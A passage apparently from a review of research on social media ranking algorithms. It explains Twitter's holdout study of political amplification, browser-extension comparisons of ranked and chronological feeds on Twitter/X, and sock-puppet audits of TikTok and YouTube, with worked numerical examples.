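| Party A together | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Party B together | 200 | 150 | −25% |

All four politicians have the same amplification, yet one party's audience triples and the other's shrinks by a quarter. If people see one tweet from each politician who reaches them, both parties go from 200 displays to 300, an increase of 50%. The gap between the parties appears only because reach counts each person once, no matter how many of a party's members they see.

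Huszár and colleagues say the two results can coexist because members' audiences overlap, but they do not report how much the audiences overlapped. Differences in audience size could have the same effect. Suppose a party has ten members with separate audiences, and ranking raises the most popular member's audience from 1,000 readers to 3,000 while the other nine stay at 100 each. The party's reach rises from 1,900 to 3,900, or by 105%, although nine of its ten members gained no readers. The group figure gives most weight to members with large audiences, while the individual comparison weights all members equally. The results without party leaders make it less likely that a handful of very popular members caused the gaps, but a few dozen popular backbenchers could still have done so.

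The individual test may also have missed a real difference between parties. Ratios within a single party ranged from below zero to 400%, and that much variation could hide a moderate gap. But the test would probably have detected a large boost to every right-wing account, so its result is evidence against the idea that Twitter boosted the right uniformly.

Belshaw, in *Twitter acknowledges right-wing bias in its algorithmic feed*, quotes Twitter's explanation that its systems do not take party or ideology into account, so two members of one party would not necessarily get the same amplification. This is true but explains little, because a system that amplified accounts for habits more common in one party would also create an association between party and amplification among individuals.

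### Results for news outlets

Unlike legislators, news outlets have no public party affiliation, so the team used bias ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, which both place US outlets on a scale from left to right. The results depended on which ratings the team used.

Under AllSides' ratings, partisan outlets had more amplification than those in the centre, and the partisan right had slightly more than the partisan left, which had 12%. Under Ad Fontes' ratings, the partisan left had low amplification, at 10.5%. Neutral outlets also had significantly less than the others, and the remaining differences were small. The two organisations agree fairly well about the right but not about the left, where Ad Fontes tends to rate outlets as more neutral. For example, AllSides rates the opinion section of the *New York Times* as left, while Ad Fontes rates it as neutral. Huszár and colleagues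 endorsed neither set of ratings.

Amplification also differed among outlets within a category. The researchers removed one outlet at a time and recalculated the category's ratio to see which outlets influenced it most. Fox News and the *New York Post* were amplified more than others in their categories, while Breitbart, which is on the far right of both scales, was amplified less. On the left, amplification was −2% for BuzzFeed and 16% for Vox.

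These percentages are far below those for politicians, probably partly because reach cannot exceed 100% of users. If 80% of holdout users already see at least one link to a left-leaning outlet in a day, ranking can raise that to 100% at most, an amplification of 25%. Few people see a given party's legislators on a given day, so their reach has much more room to grow. The politicians' 167% and the news outlets' 12% are therefore not reliable measures of how strongly ranking favours each.

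Under the AllSides ratings, partisan news outlets got more amplification than centrist ones. Huszár and colleagues add that a partisan outlet in this sense consistently favours one side in its reporting, and need not promote extreme views. The Conversation summarised the news results as showing that far-left and far-right outlets had no significant advantage over moderate ones, but the study's finding about extremes concerned political parties rather than news outlets.

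### Interference between the groups

On a social network, one person's treatment often affects another person's result. Randomised experiments usually assume that it doesn't, so this interference biases a comparison between groups. For example, ranking may show a politician's tweet to someone in the ranked group, who retweets it, and a follower in the holdout group then sees the retweet in a chronological feed. The holdout group's own feeds were not ranked, but ranking could still affect what they saw because nearly everyone else on the platform had a ranked feed.

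If 10% of users would see a party's tweets on an entirely chronological Twitter and 20% see them with ranking, true amplification is 100%. If retweets from users with ranked timelines raise the holdout group's figure to 14%, measured amplification is 20 ÷ 14 − 1, or 43%. Huszár and colleagues expected interference to make the groups more alike in this way, and concluded that their figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

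The direction is plausible but not certain, because ranked users also retweet jokes, football and celebrities. If those retweets push the party's tweets below the point where holdout users stop scrolling, the holdout figure might fall from 10% to 8%, and measured amplification would rise to 150%.

Interference also matters for the comparison between parties, even if it lowers every ratio. Suppose ranking doubles the exposure of both a left-wing and a right-wing party, from 10% to 20%. If the left's supporters retweet more, the holdout group's exposure might rise to 14% for the left and only 11% for the right. The measured amplification would then be 43% for the left and 82% for the right, although ranking had the same effect on both. Nothing in the study shows that this happened. But the argument that the figures are conservative applies to each party's ratio separately, and does not establish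 that the gap between parties is also underestimated. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot give an unbiased estimate of the causal effect. They chose simple comparisons because they did not trust the available statistical corrections to remove the bias on such a complicated network.

### What the ranked group received

Twitter kept changing the ranked feed during the experiment and used differences between the two groups to decide what to change, so the treatment was partly a product of the experiment. It did not train its ranking models on the holdout group's data, but it routinely tested their predictions on that group before adopting new features. The ratios describe the mixture of versions in use between April and August 2020, and an earlier or later version might have produced different ratios. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social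 media* makes a similar point about the 2016 US election, when Twitter's ranking may have differed substantially from the version in Twitter's study.

The holdout group also received algorithmic recommendations. Its members still got personalised search results, trends, notifications, emails and suggestions of accounts to follow, and algorithms chose the advertisements in their timelines. The account suggestions matter most, because followers gained through them raise a party's exposure in both groups, an effect the ratio does not measure. The Conversation described the group as people who had never received automatically recommended tweets in their feeds, which is right only about organic tweets in the home timeline.

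The study's ranked group included some people who were not using the ranked feed. On phones they could switch to seeing the newest tweets first, although the app returned to ranking after a period of inactivity. Keeping them in the group preserves the random assignment, because people who switch probably differ from people who don't, but it understates the effect of ranking. If ranking doubles exposure from 10% to 20% and a tenth of the ranked group has switched it off, average exposure in that group is 19%, and measured amplification is 90% instead of 100%.

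### Averages over all users

An amplification ratio for a whole country combines users who like a party with users who detest it. *Auditing the audits* used a simulation to test whether this hides anything. Using data from volunteers who had installed a browser add-on, the researchers trained models to predict likes and retweets. They then built ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days in March 2023.

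Across all users, the simulated ranking amplified the right more than the left, as in Twitter's study. The simulated feeds contained 69.6% more tweets by far-right members of parliament when ranked than when in chronological order. But when the researchers divided users by political leaning, ranking mostly showed people more tweets from their own side. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party. However, far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians, apparently because both groups were hostile to elites.

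A ranking rule that treats both sides identically can still amplify one side more than the other in the national average. Suppose a country has 60 right-leaning and 40 left-leaning users. In a chronological feed, each sees eight political tweets from their own side and two from the other. For every user, ranking increases displays of tweets from their own side by 50% and cuts displays of tweets from the other side by 30%. Total displays of right-wing tweets rise from 560 to 776, or 39%, and those of left-wing tweets rise from 440 to 564, or 28%. The increase is larger for the right only because more of the users are right-leaning.

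The simulation also shows how much the choice of reach as the measure matters. Ranking reduced the number of far-left users who saw anything from the far-left party La France Insoumise by 9.7%, but it increased displays of the party's tweets to those users by 34.4%. Twitter's study measured only reach, so it would have recorded only the decrease.

Unlike Twitter's feed, the simulated feed used only likes and retweets, gave them equal weight, and left out tweets from accounts the user did not follow. Its amplification figures ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, whereas those in Twitter's study were all above 100%. The simulation therefore shows that a preference for users' own side could have produced the pattern Twitter found, but not that it did. Twitter could have checked this by dividing its users in the same way.

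### The missing cause

Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gaps, and left the question to further research. Twitter took the same position. In an interview for Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, and her colleague Jutta Williams were confident that the pattern was real but could only guess at the reasons. One guess was that right-wing politicians might tweet in ways that attract more comments, which raise a tweet's ranking. Williams said that the weights in the ranking might also contribute, though nobody had intended a political effect.

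NYU’s Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), proposed a more specific version. Twitter users say a tweet has been "ratioed" when it gets more replies and quote tweets than retweets, which usually means that people are attacking it. The researchers gave each tweet by a member of Congress a score:

score = (quote tweets + replies − retweets) ÷ (quote tweets + replies + retweets)

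A tweet with 400 replies and quotes and 200 retweets scores 200 ÷ 600, or 0.33. The two members with the highest median scores in 2021 were Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, Democrats who had blocked several of their party's measures. The next 18 were all Republicans, and more conservative members had higher scores on average. If Twitter's software treated angry replies the same as other engagement, mockery could have increased these politicians' exposure.

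The Center cautioned that its data did not prove this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The data cover only one country, but the pattern appeared in six. If hostile replies increased the amplification of conservative politicians in general, individual Republicans should also have been amplified more than individual Democrats, but Huszár and colleagues found no such association. The hypothesis could still hold if the effect was limited to a few members with large audiences. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since ranking may have shown conservative tweets to opponents, who then replied. Outsiders could not settle this at the time because, as *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* points out, Twitter did not yet publish view counts.

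Even with Twitter's records, the effects of ranking are hard to separate from those of users' behaviour. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025) cites former Twitter scientists among those who argue that algorithmic effects are deceptively difficult to measure, because the software learns from users' preferences. The holdout experiment tested ranking as a whole, so it could not isolate the effect of one part, such as the weight given to a reply.

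### What outsiders could check

Five of the six researchers were or had been Twitter employees, the sixth was a paid consultant, and three had a financial interest in the company. Huszár and colleagues say they tried to limit Twitter's influence by choosing the hypotheses and methods themselves and writing the hypotheses down in November 2019, though they did not publish that document. Other teams at Twitter prompted two changes that improved the study. The public policy team objected to studying only the United States and Britain, and several teams objected to relying on a single set of bias ratings.

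Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper before submission. Twitter could have refused, although the researchers knew of no case where it had. They report that these teams asked for no changes. The result was awkward for Twitter, so the company is less likely to have shaped it, but outsiders had to trust the researchers' account of the review.

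Researchers who wanted Twitter's aggregated data had to request it, accept the company's developer terms and agree not to pass it on. The news files gave the daily number of people in each group who saw links to each category of outlet and to each of the 150 largest outlets, so an outsider could recalculate the amplification ratios from the counts. The party file contained only final percentages, one for each bootstrap resample. An outsider could use them to redraw the charts and check the error estimates, but could not recalculate a party's amplification from its reach in the two groups.

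The files listed the legislators' accounts but not their individual amplification ratios, so outside researchers could not test the finding that party made no difference to individual legislators' amplification. They also could not measure the overlap between politicians' audiences, count displays instead of reach, or divide users by political leaning. These analyses would show what caused the gap between the Canadian parties. Twitter announced in 2021 that it was finalising a partnership to let outside researchers reproduce such work using privacy-protecting technology.

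Later researchers have worked with volunteers instead. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* adapts the ratio to the tweets published by the accounts each user follows, and *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares ranked tweets with a chronological baseline. An outsider repeating the 2021 study would need a platform that still kept a holdout group and a legal right to that platform's records. EU law might provide that right.

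## Comparing the two feeds of real users

Outside researchers have no holdout group like Twitter's, but they can record a volunteer's ranked and chronological feeds at nearly the same moment, so each volunteer provides their own baseline. The recordings include the posts themselves, so researchers can test whether ranking favours angry or insulting posts and whether readers wanted to see them. The main results come from Twitter in early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, and from X in late 2024. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also recorded feeds during a field experiment on X.

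### From the browser to an average

Smitha Milli and colleagues describe the full procedure in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 US adults from 11 to 27 February 2023 through a website that pays people for online tasks. Participants had to use the Chrome browser, open Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

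Each participant installed a browser extension, a small program that can read the pages a browser displays. The extension copied the top tweets from the participant's ranked feed and hid the page until it finished. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's interface for outside programs to request the newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

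Participants then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said which emotions its author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility towards the other side. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, which gave similar results.

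The last step is to subtract each person's chronological-feed figure from their ranked-feed figure, then average the differences. Suppose Nadia follows political commentators, and six of the ten tweets in her ranked feed are angry, compared with five in her chronological feed. Omar follows cooks, and his figures are one and zero. Ranking adds one angry tweet for each of them, so the average effect is one tweet in ten. Comparing Nadia's ranked feed with Omar's chronological feed would give a difference of six, five of which would be due to whom they follow. Large random groups would also even out such differences, but comparing each person's own two feeds requires far fewer people.

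As in Twitter's study, the researchers used a permutation test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. This time they swapped the labels "ranked" and "chronological" within each participant's data.

### Angry and hostile tweets

Milli and colleagues preregistered their study, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary within the chronological feed. If anger ratings there had an SD of 0.8 points, an effect of 0.5 SD would be 0.4 points.

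| Effect of the ranked feed, in SD | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 SD). They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since a platform wants its users to return, but readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety as well as more happiness.

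The effects look smaller as percentages. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. These differences correspond to amplification of about 19% for anger and 21% for hostility. Just over half of the political tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow therefore expressed anger even without ranking.

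The ranked feed did not hide opposing views either. Tweets from the reader's opponents rose from 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%.

The question about wanting to see a tweet addresses the objection that ranking may give users what they want, which no chronological baseline can answer. Nadia, for example, may follow a commentator for his angriest tweets and be glad when the software picks them out, as she would have done herself with finer controls. But participants wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with ranking. When behaviour and stated preferences conflict like this, economists often trust behaviour more, because people may give survey answers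 that make them look good. Some participants may have enjoyed an angry tweet and been reluctant to say so.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. Each participant had rated about 20 different tweets, and the researchers scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random. If Nadia said yes to seven tweets, was indifferent to eight and said no to five, her new feed would contain those seven and three drawn at random from the eight.

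The stated-preference feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides than the ranked feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed roughly the same. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about the two sides. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed calmer while showing people more of what they already believe.

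The researchers avoided much of this problem by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random. Nadia's three remaining places would go to the civil tweets among the eight she felt indifferent about. This version of the rule greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

These analyses were exploratory, and the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement ranking. Civil tweets from opponents may have been too rare in that pool to show whether people would welcome them. The simulation also used each person's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them for thousands of posts from a small number of surveys. A real feed of this kind would therefore match people's wishes less closely.

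Platforms also have a commercial reason to hesitate, because they earn money from the time people spend on them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives some evidence that the cost may be smaller than they fear. People were less likely to choose recommendations based on their ideal preferences than ones based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them less. But they felt their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets users set the importance of broad values and then reorders their Twitter feeds to match.

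### Comparing the feed with everything followed accounts published

Paul Bouchaud, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi used a different baseline in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*. Their extension, Horus, recorded the tweets that appeared on French volunteers' screens during ordinary use. They compared these with all the tweets that the followed accounts had published over two weeks, rather than with a chronological feed. For a set of tweets G from followed accounts:

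amplification of G = (displayed tweets in G ÷ (published tweets in G × display rate) − 1) × 100%

The display rate is the fraction of all tweets from followed accounts that appeared on the screen. Suppose the accounts a volunteer follows published 2,000 tweets and 200 appeared, a rate of 10%. If 40 of the 2,000 were insulting, four should appear if the ranking treats them like other tweets. If six appear, amplification is 50%. The baseline here is the random draw from followed accounts described earlier.

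The main analysis covered 463 people who used Twitter on a desktop computer in March and early April 2023. In a separate analysis of individual tweets from 14 January to 7 February, toxic tweets (insults, threats and obscenities) were amplified by 49%. In an earlier sample of 101 people, from December and early January, the figure was 32%. Only about 2.2% of the tweets from followed accounts were toxic, so a 49% increase would raise their share to about 3.3%.

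Political amplification varied with the volunteers' own politics. The algorithm amplified far-left accounts by 22% for far-left volunteers, and it also showed centre-left volunteers more from accounts close to their own views. For centre-right volunteers, it reduced the visibility of accounts close to their own views by 24% and amplified accounts further right by 88%. There were only 33 centre-right volunteers, and the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure runs from 31% to 168%. There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse.

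Accounts that tweeted less than 1.4 times a week gained 162%, while those that tweeted more than ten times a day lost 22%, as one would expect if the feed limits repeated tweets from one author. The ratio leaves out tweets from accounts the volunteers did not follow, which made up about 37% of their feeds. Bouchaud and colleagues found that far-right tweets were roughly two to four times as common among these as among tweets from followed accounts, depending on the volunteers' politics. Milli and colleagues included both kinds of tweets, so their results combine the effects of reordering tweets from followed accounts and adding tweets from other accounts.

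### Accounts that gained under Musk

Neither study explains why some accounts gained exposure. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Alexandros Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the February 2023 recordings to identify which accounts gained exposure and what they had in common. Because they used data from the same 806 people, their study cannot independently confirm the first.

Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones of similar age, education, income and other characteristics. They classified each account's politics by which participants followed it, then counted how many of these 376 participants had the account in each feed.

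Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179, an amplification of 90% by reach. The conservative commentator Jack Posobiec's reach rose from 31 participants to 63. The Associated Press fell from 52 to 12, and the *New York Times* from 56 to 23. The average participant's ranked recording contained about 47 different accounts, compared with about 85 in the chronological one, so most accounts had to lose some reach. A loss alone therefore does not show that Twitter's software singled out an account. But right-leaning accounts did better than left-leaning ones among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

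The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each characteristic related to the change in reach, holding the others constant. It covered 2,667 accounts with at least three followers among the participants. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter gained an average of 1.5 more participants than comparable accounts. Accounts that posted more "agitating" tweets, which stir up conflict, also gained reach. Accounts lost reach if they had business or government verification, posted more links or posted more about politics.

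Right-leaning accounts were more likely to have the characteristics associated with gains. On average, 30% of their tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 17% of right-leaning accounts and 4% of left-leaning ones. After the regression controlled for these differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that behaviour and Musk's attention probably explain the right's gains better than political affiliation does.

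The conclusion is reasonable for right-leaning accounts, but it doesn't fully explain the results for left-leaning ones, which still lost reach compared with neutral accounts after the same regression adjustments. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since Musk may have replied to accounts because the ranked feed was already promoting them to him and everyone else. A link with Musk's attention does little to show that the feed is politically neutral, because he owns the platform and mostly interacts with one side.

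### Users' values and the values ranking favours

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether ranking favours posts that express the values users say they hold. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. An extension recorded each user's For You feed and feed of followed accounts. They also measured each user's values using a standard psychological list of 19, such as tradition, caring and personal security.

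A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in the For You feed. Posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society were more likely to appear, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone were less likely to.

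Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare these results with people's own values. The correlation is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

| What they compared with users' own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
| Values favoured by ranking, all users | −0.15 |
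| Values favoured by ranking, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values favoured by ranking, Republicans | −0.04 |

People had followed accounts that roughly shared their values, but X's software tended to select posts that did not. The tendency is weak, since −0.15 is much closer to 0 than to −1. A replication again found a gap between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the parties than for the claim that ranking goes against Republicans' values.

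The proposed explanation is that people reply to posts they disagree with, and the software counts a reply as a sign of interest. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the correlation for replies was close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. If Democrats argue more with posts they dislike, the software could show them more such posts.

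The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of individual behaviour used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. If the same share applies to the 961, the result depends on about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. An experiment could change the weight of replies for randomly chosen users, but only X can make that change.

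### Volunteers, labels and the first ten posts

Comparing each person's two feeds removes differences between people from the calculation, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical. Suppose ranking adds two angry posts to the feed of each person who cares about politics and none to anyone else's. If 80% of volunteers care about politics but only 30% of all users do, the study's average will be 1.6 posts when the true average is 0.6. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% in a national survey of Twitter users. Bouchaud and colleagues recruited through newspapers, radio and advertisements, and offered volunteers a report on the political diversity of their feeds, which would appeal most to people interested in politics. Quotas like those in the 2024 study help with party and gender, but they cannot correct for willingness to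 install a program that records one's feed.

These extensions also run in desktop browsers, so they miss what people see on their phones. If people read news on their computers and watch comedy on their phones, the platform's algorithm may come to rank posts differently on each device, and the extensions would record only the desktop feed.

The first ten posts are only the start of a typical visit, since the *Crowdsourced audit* found that people saw an average of 30 tweets per session. Milli and colleagues got similar results with any cut-off from five to ten, but did not test longer feeds. Their survey also made people consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. This may exaggerate a feed's effect on a reader's mood, although it should not affect the counts of angry tweets.

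Language models mislabel some posts, which can hide real differences between the feeds. Suppose 30% of posts in the ranked feed and 20% in the chronological one are agitating, and a model correctly flags 70% of agitating posts but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The measured shares will be 28% and 22%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. Errors that differ between the feeds are worse, because they can create a gap or reverse one. For example, a model that reads only text will miss hostile pictures, so it will underestimate hostility more in whichever feed has more of them. Efstratiou and colleagues checked their label for agitating tweets against 200 tweets that one of them had labelled by hand. The model scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, which is acceptable for averages over many tweets but poor for judging any single account.

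The two feeds also influence each other, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors who learn that angry posts do well may write more of them. Both effects make the feeds more alike, so the comparison probably underestimates what ranking has done over several years. Unfollowing can work in the opposite direction.

### X's reply and how to check it

Platforms keep changing their software, so a recording reflects only the version in use that day. Three days after the February 2023 recordings began, Platformer reported that Musk had created a special system for showing users his tweets first. The prominence of his account in those recordings may therefore be due to a short-lived change.

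The same problem arose when the study of users' values appeared in August 2026. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X did not answer a request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post. He confirmed that X's ranking had once favoured replies and that angry replies had brought people more "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), but said this was no longer true. The month before, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which he said had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

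Bier's post supports the view that predicted replies were promoting such material, but it does not contradict the study, whose data came from 2024. The post also addresses a slightly different question, because Epstein and colleagues measured the values that posts express, not whether the posts provoke anger. A polite post in favour of tradition would count as misaligned for a reader who ranks tradition last. *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) nevertheless described the finding in Bier's terms.

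The change could even make the measured misalignment worse, depending on what "friend" means. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A cousin's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.105. A post by a politician the user follows in order to argue with him has chances of 2% and 1%, so it scores 0.07. If every followed account counts as a friend, the reply weight rises to 75 for both posts, and the politician's post ranks first with 0.77 to the photo's 0.175. If only people who follow each other count as friends, the politician's post stays at 0.07 and the photo remains first. Under either definition, posts from strangers would fall relative to friends' posts, which could reduce ragebait overall, but the study measured ranking only among posts from followed accounts.

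X could settle the matter by publishing its definitions of "friend" and "ragebait" and the results of a test in which some randomly chosen users kept the old weights. Outsiders would need recordings of the same people's feeds from before and after the change in July 2026, labelled the same way. The chronological feeds would show how much of any fall in anger came from less provocative news. If the share of angry posts fell from 50% to 30% in the ranked feeds and from 35% to 25% in the chronological ones, the gap due to ranking would have shrunk from 15 points to five, which is a large improvement but threefold rather than tenfold.

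## Sock-puppet audits: how they are run and what they found

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create the accounts themselves and give each one a set of interests. This lets them choose what each account's history contains, which they cannot do with volunteers who have used the platform for years. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, described this as one of five ways to audit a platform. The other four were to read its code, survey or observe its users, send it automated queries, and hire people to act as testers.

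Sock-puppet audits are based on tests for discrimination in hiring, in which researchers send employers matching job applications under different names. If two accounts differ in only one respect, that difference should explain any systematic gap between their feeds. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, used automated accounts for this reason. Researchers use automated accounts even though platforms' terms of service usually forbid them.

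### One audit from start to finish

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) tested whether TikTok shows left-leaning and right-leaning users different comments under the same video. This required accounts that differed in their apparent politics but were otherwise similar.

The researchers created 25 accounts with stated ages between 22 and 25. Ten would receive a left-leaning history and ten a right-leaning one. The other five were controls and would have no history.

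In a pilot, Yan and Wu tried to train accounts by having them watch a large number of partisan videos, but this had little effect on the politics of what TikTok recommended. They then had each account search for five partisan channels by name each day for three days and watch ten videos from each channel. They paired left-wing and right-wing channels of the same type and roughly similar popularity, though some pairs had very different numbers of followers. MSNBC had 3.9 million on TikTok, while its counterpart Newsmax had 162,100.

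Before starting their measurements, Yan and Wu checked whether TikTok's recommendations reflected each account's assigned politics. They requested the recommendations without playing the videos, since playing them could have changed later recommendations, and labelled about 60 videos per account by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the opposing one. Seventeen of the 20 trained accounts passed, four of them after extra days of training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right, while 41% of those recommended to the right-leaning accounts leaned right and 6% leaned left.

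Without this check, a null result would be ambiguous. If both groups had seen the same comments, the reason could be either that TikTok does not personalise comments or that it had not detected the accounts' politics. The check also means that the results describe only the accounts on which training worked.

The 17 accounts and the five controls next opened 65 videos from centrist channels and recorded the first 50 comments under each, in order. To choose videos with plenty of comments from both sides, Yan and Wu had used the language model GPT-4o to label a sample of comments from each candidate video. The model's labels matched human labels 84% of the time on a test set of 100 comments.

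Auditors also have to prevent one test from affecting the next. Browsers store cookies, small files that let a platform recognise a returning visitor, so a reused sock puppet brings its old history with it. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) used each sock puppet only once, in an isolated browser container. They were testing whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian-language videos, as many parents there fear. Sock puppets that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new ones did. That comparison would have been invalid if the new sock puppets had kept cookies from earlier runs.

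### Twin accounts and random variation

Two accounts with the same settings and history rarely see the same feed, because the platform may place them in different A/B tests and new posts arrive between refreshes. Auditors therefore run several copies of each account, called twins, and check whether accounts in different groups differ more than twins do. Suppose a left-leaning account and a right-leaning one share only four of their first ten videos, while two left-leaning accounts with identical training share five. The first pair differs in six videos and the twins differ in five, so most of the difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning accounts would have arisen even if their politics were the same.

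For each video, Yan and Wu compared the comment lists of every pair of accounts and ranked the pairs from most to least alike. They then calculated:

R = (average rank of pairs from different groups − average rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (N(N − 1) ÷ 4)

N is the number of accounts. With two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts, there are six pairs, two of them twins. If the twins are the two most similar pairs, their average rank is 1.5 and the average of the other four is 4.5. The difference is 3 and the divisor is also 3, so R is 1. If the twins rank third and fourth instead, both averages are 3.5, so R is 0, meaning that politics made no difference beyond ordinary variation.

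Nearly all the accounts saw the same top ten comments, whatever their politics, but the order differed more. R for the order was above 0.25 on over a quarter of the videos and close to zero on most. TikTok therefore seems to have personalised the order of comments on some videos, but not the selection. Without twins, Yan and Wu could have mistaken ordinary reshuffling on the other videos for a political effect.

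The number of identical accounts in each group limits how small an effect an audit can detect. Suppose the share of political videos varies among identical accounts with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With five accounts in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone. With 20 in each group, it falls to about three. A real difference of two points would be hard to detect in either case.

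### Political recommendations on YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets to test whether YouTube recommends videos that match a user's politics, and whether the recommendations become more extreme as the user keeps watching. With so many sock puppets, random variation was only a minor problem.

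Both tests required a political rating for hundreds of thousands of videos. Haroon and colleagues found people who had tweeted a link to a video and counted how many well-known partisan accounts those people followed. With R as the count on the right and L as the count on the left:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 30 right-wing accounts and ten left-wing ones, its slant is (30 − 10) ÷ 40, or 0.5. The researchers divided the scale, which runs from −1 to +1, into five equal categories: very left, left, centre, right and very right. A slant of 0.5 counts as right. The method rates a video by its audience on Twitter, not its content.

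Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos chosen at random from one category. None signed in to a Google account, because each account would have required a phone number. YouTube had to recognise them by their cookies instead. The researchers then recorded the first eight videos on each homepage, about as many as a user sees without scrolling.

| Accounts trained on | First video in the same category | First video on the same side | First eight in the same category | First eight on the same side |
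|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very-left videos | 58.0% | 77% | 33.6% | 57.2% |
| Very-right videos | 65.5% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 68.7% |

Training clearly affected the homepage, most of all its first video, but recommendations from the other side still appeared. The first video was right or very right 16% of the time for the very-left accounts, and left or very left 8% of the time for the very-right accounts.

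The centre accounts provide a baseline. Their first recommendation was a very-right video 24.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the very-right accounts, which is an amplification of 65.5 ÷ 24.1 − 1, or 172%. But the baseline leaned right. About 44% of the centre accounts' first recommendations were right or very right, and only about a quarter were left or very left. Haroon and colleagues also trained just over 30 accounts on a mixture of 40% very-left, 20% centre and 40% very-right videos, and these accounts' homepages leaned heavily to the right.

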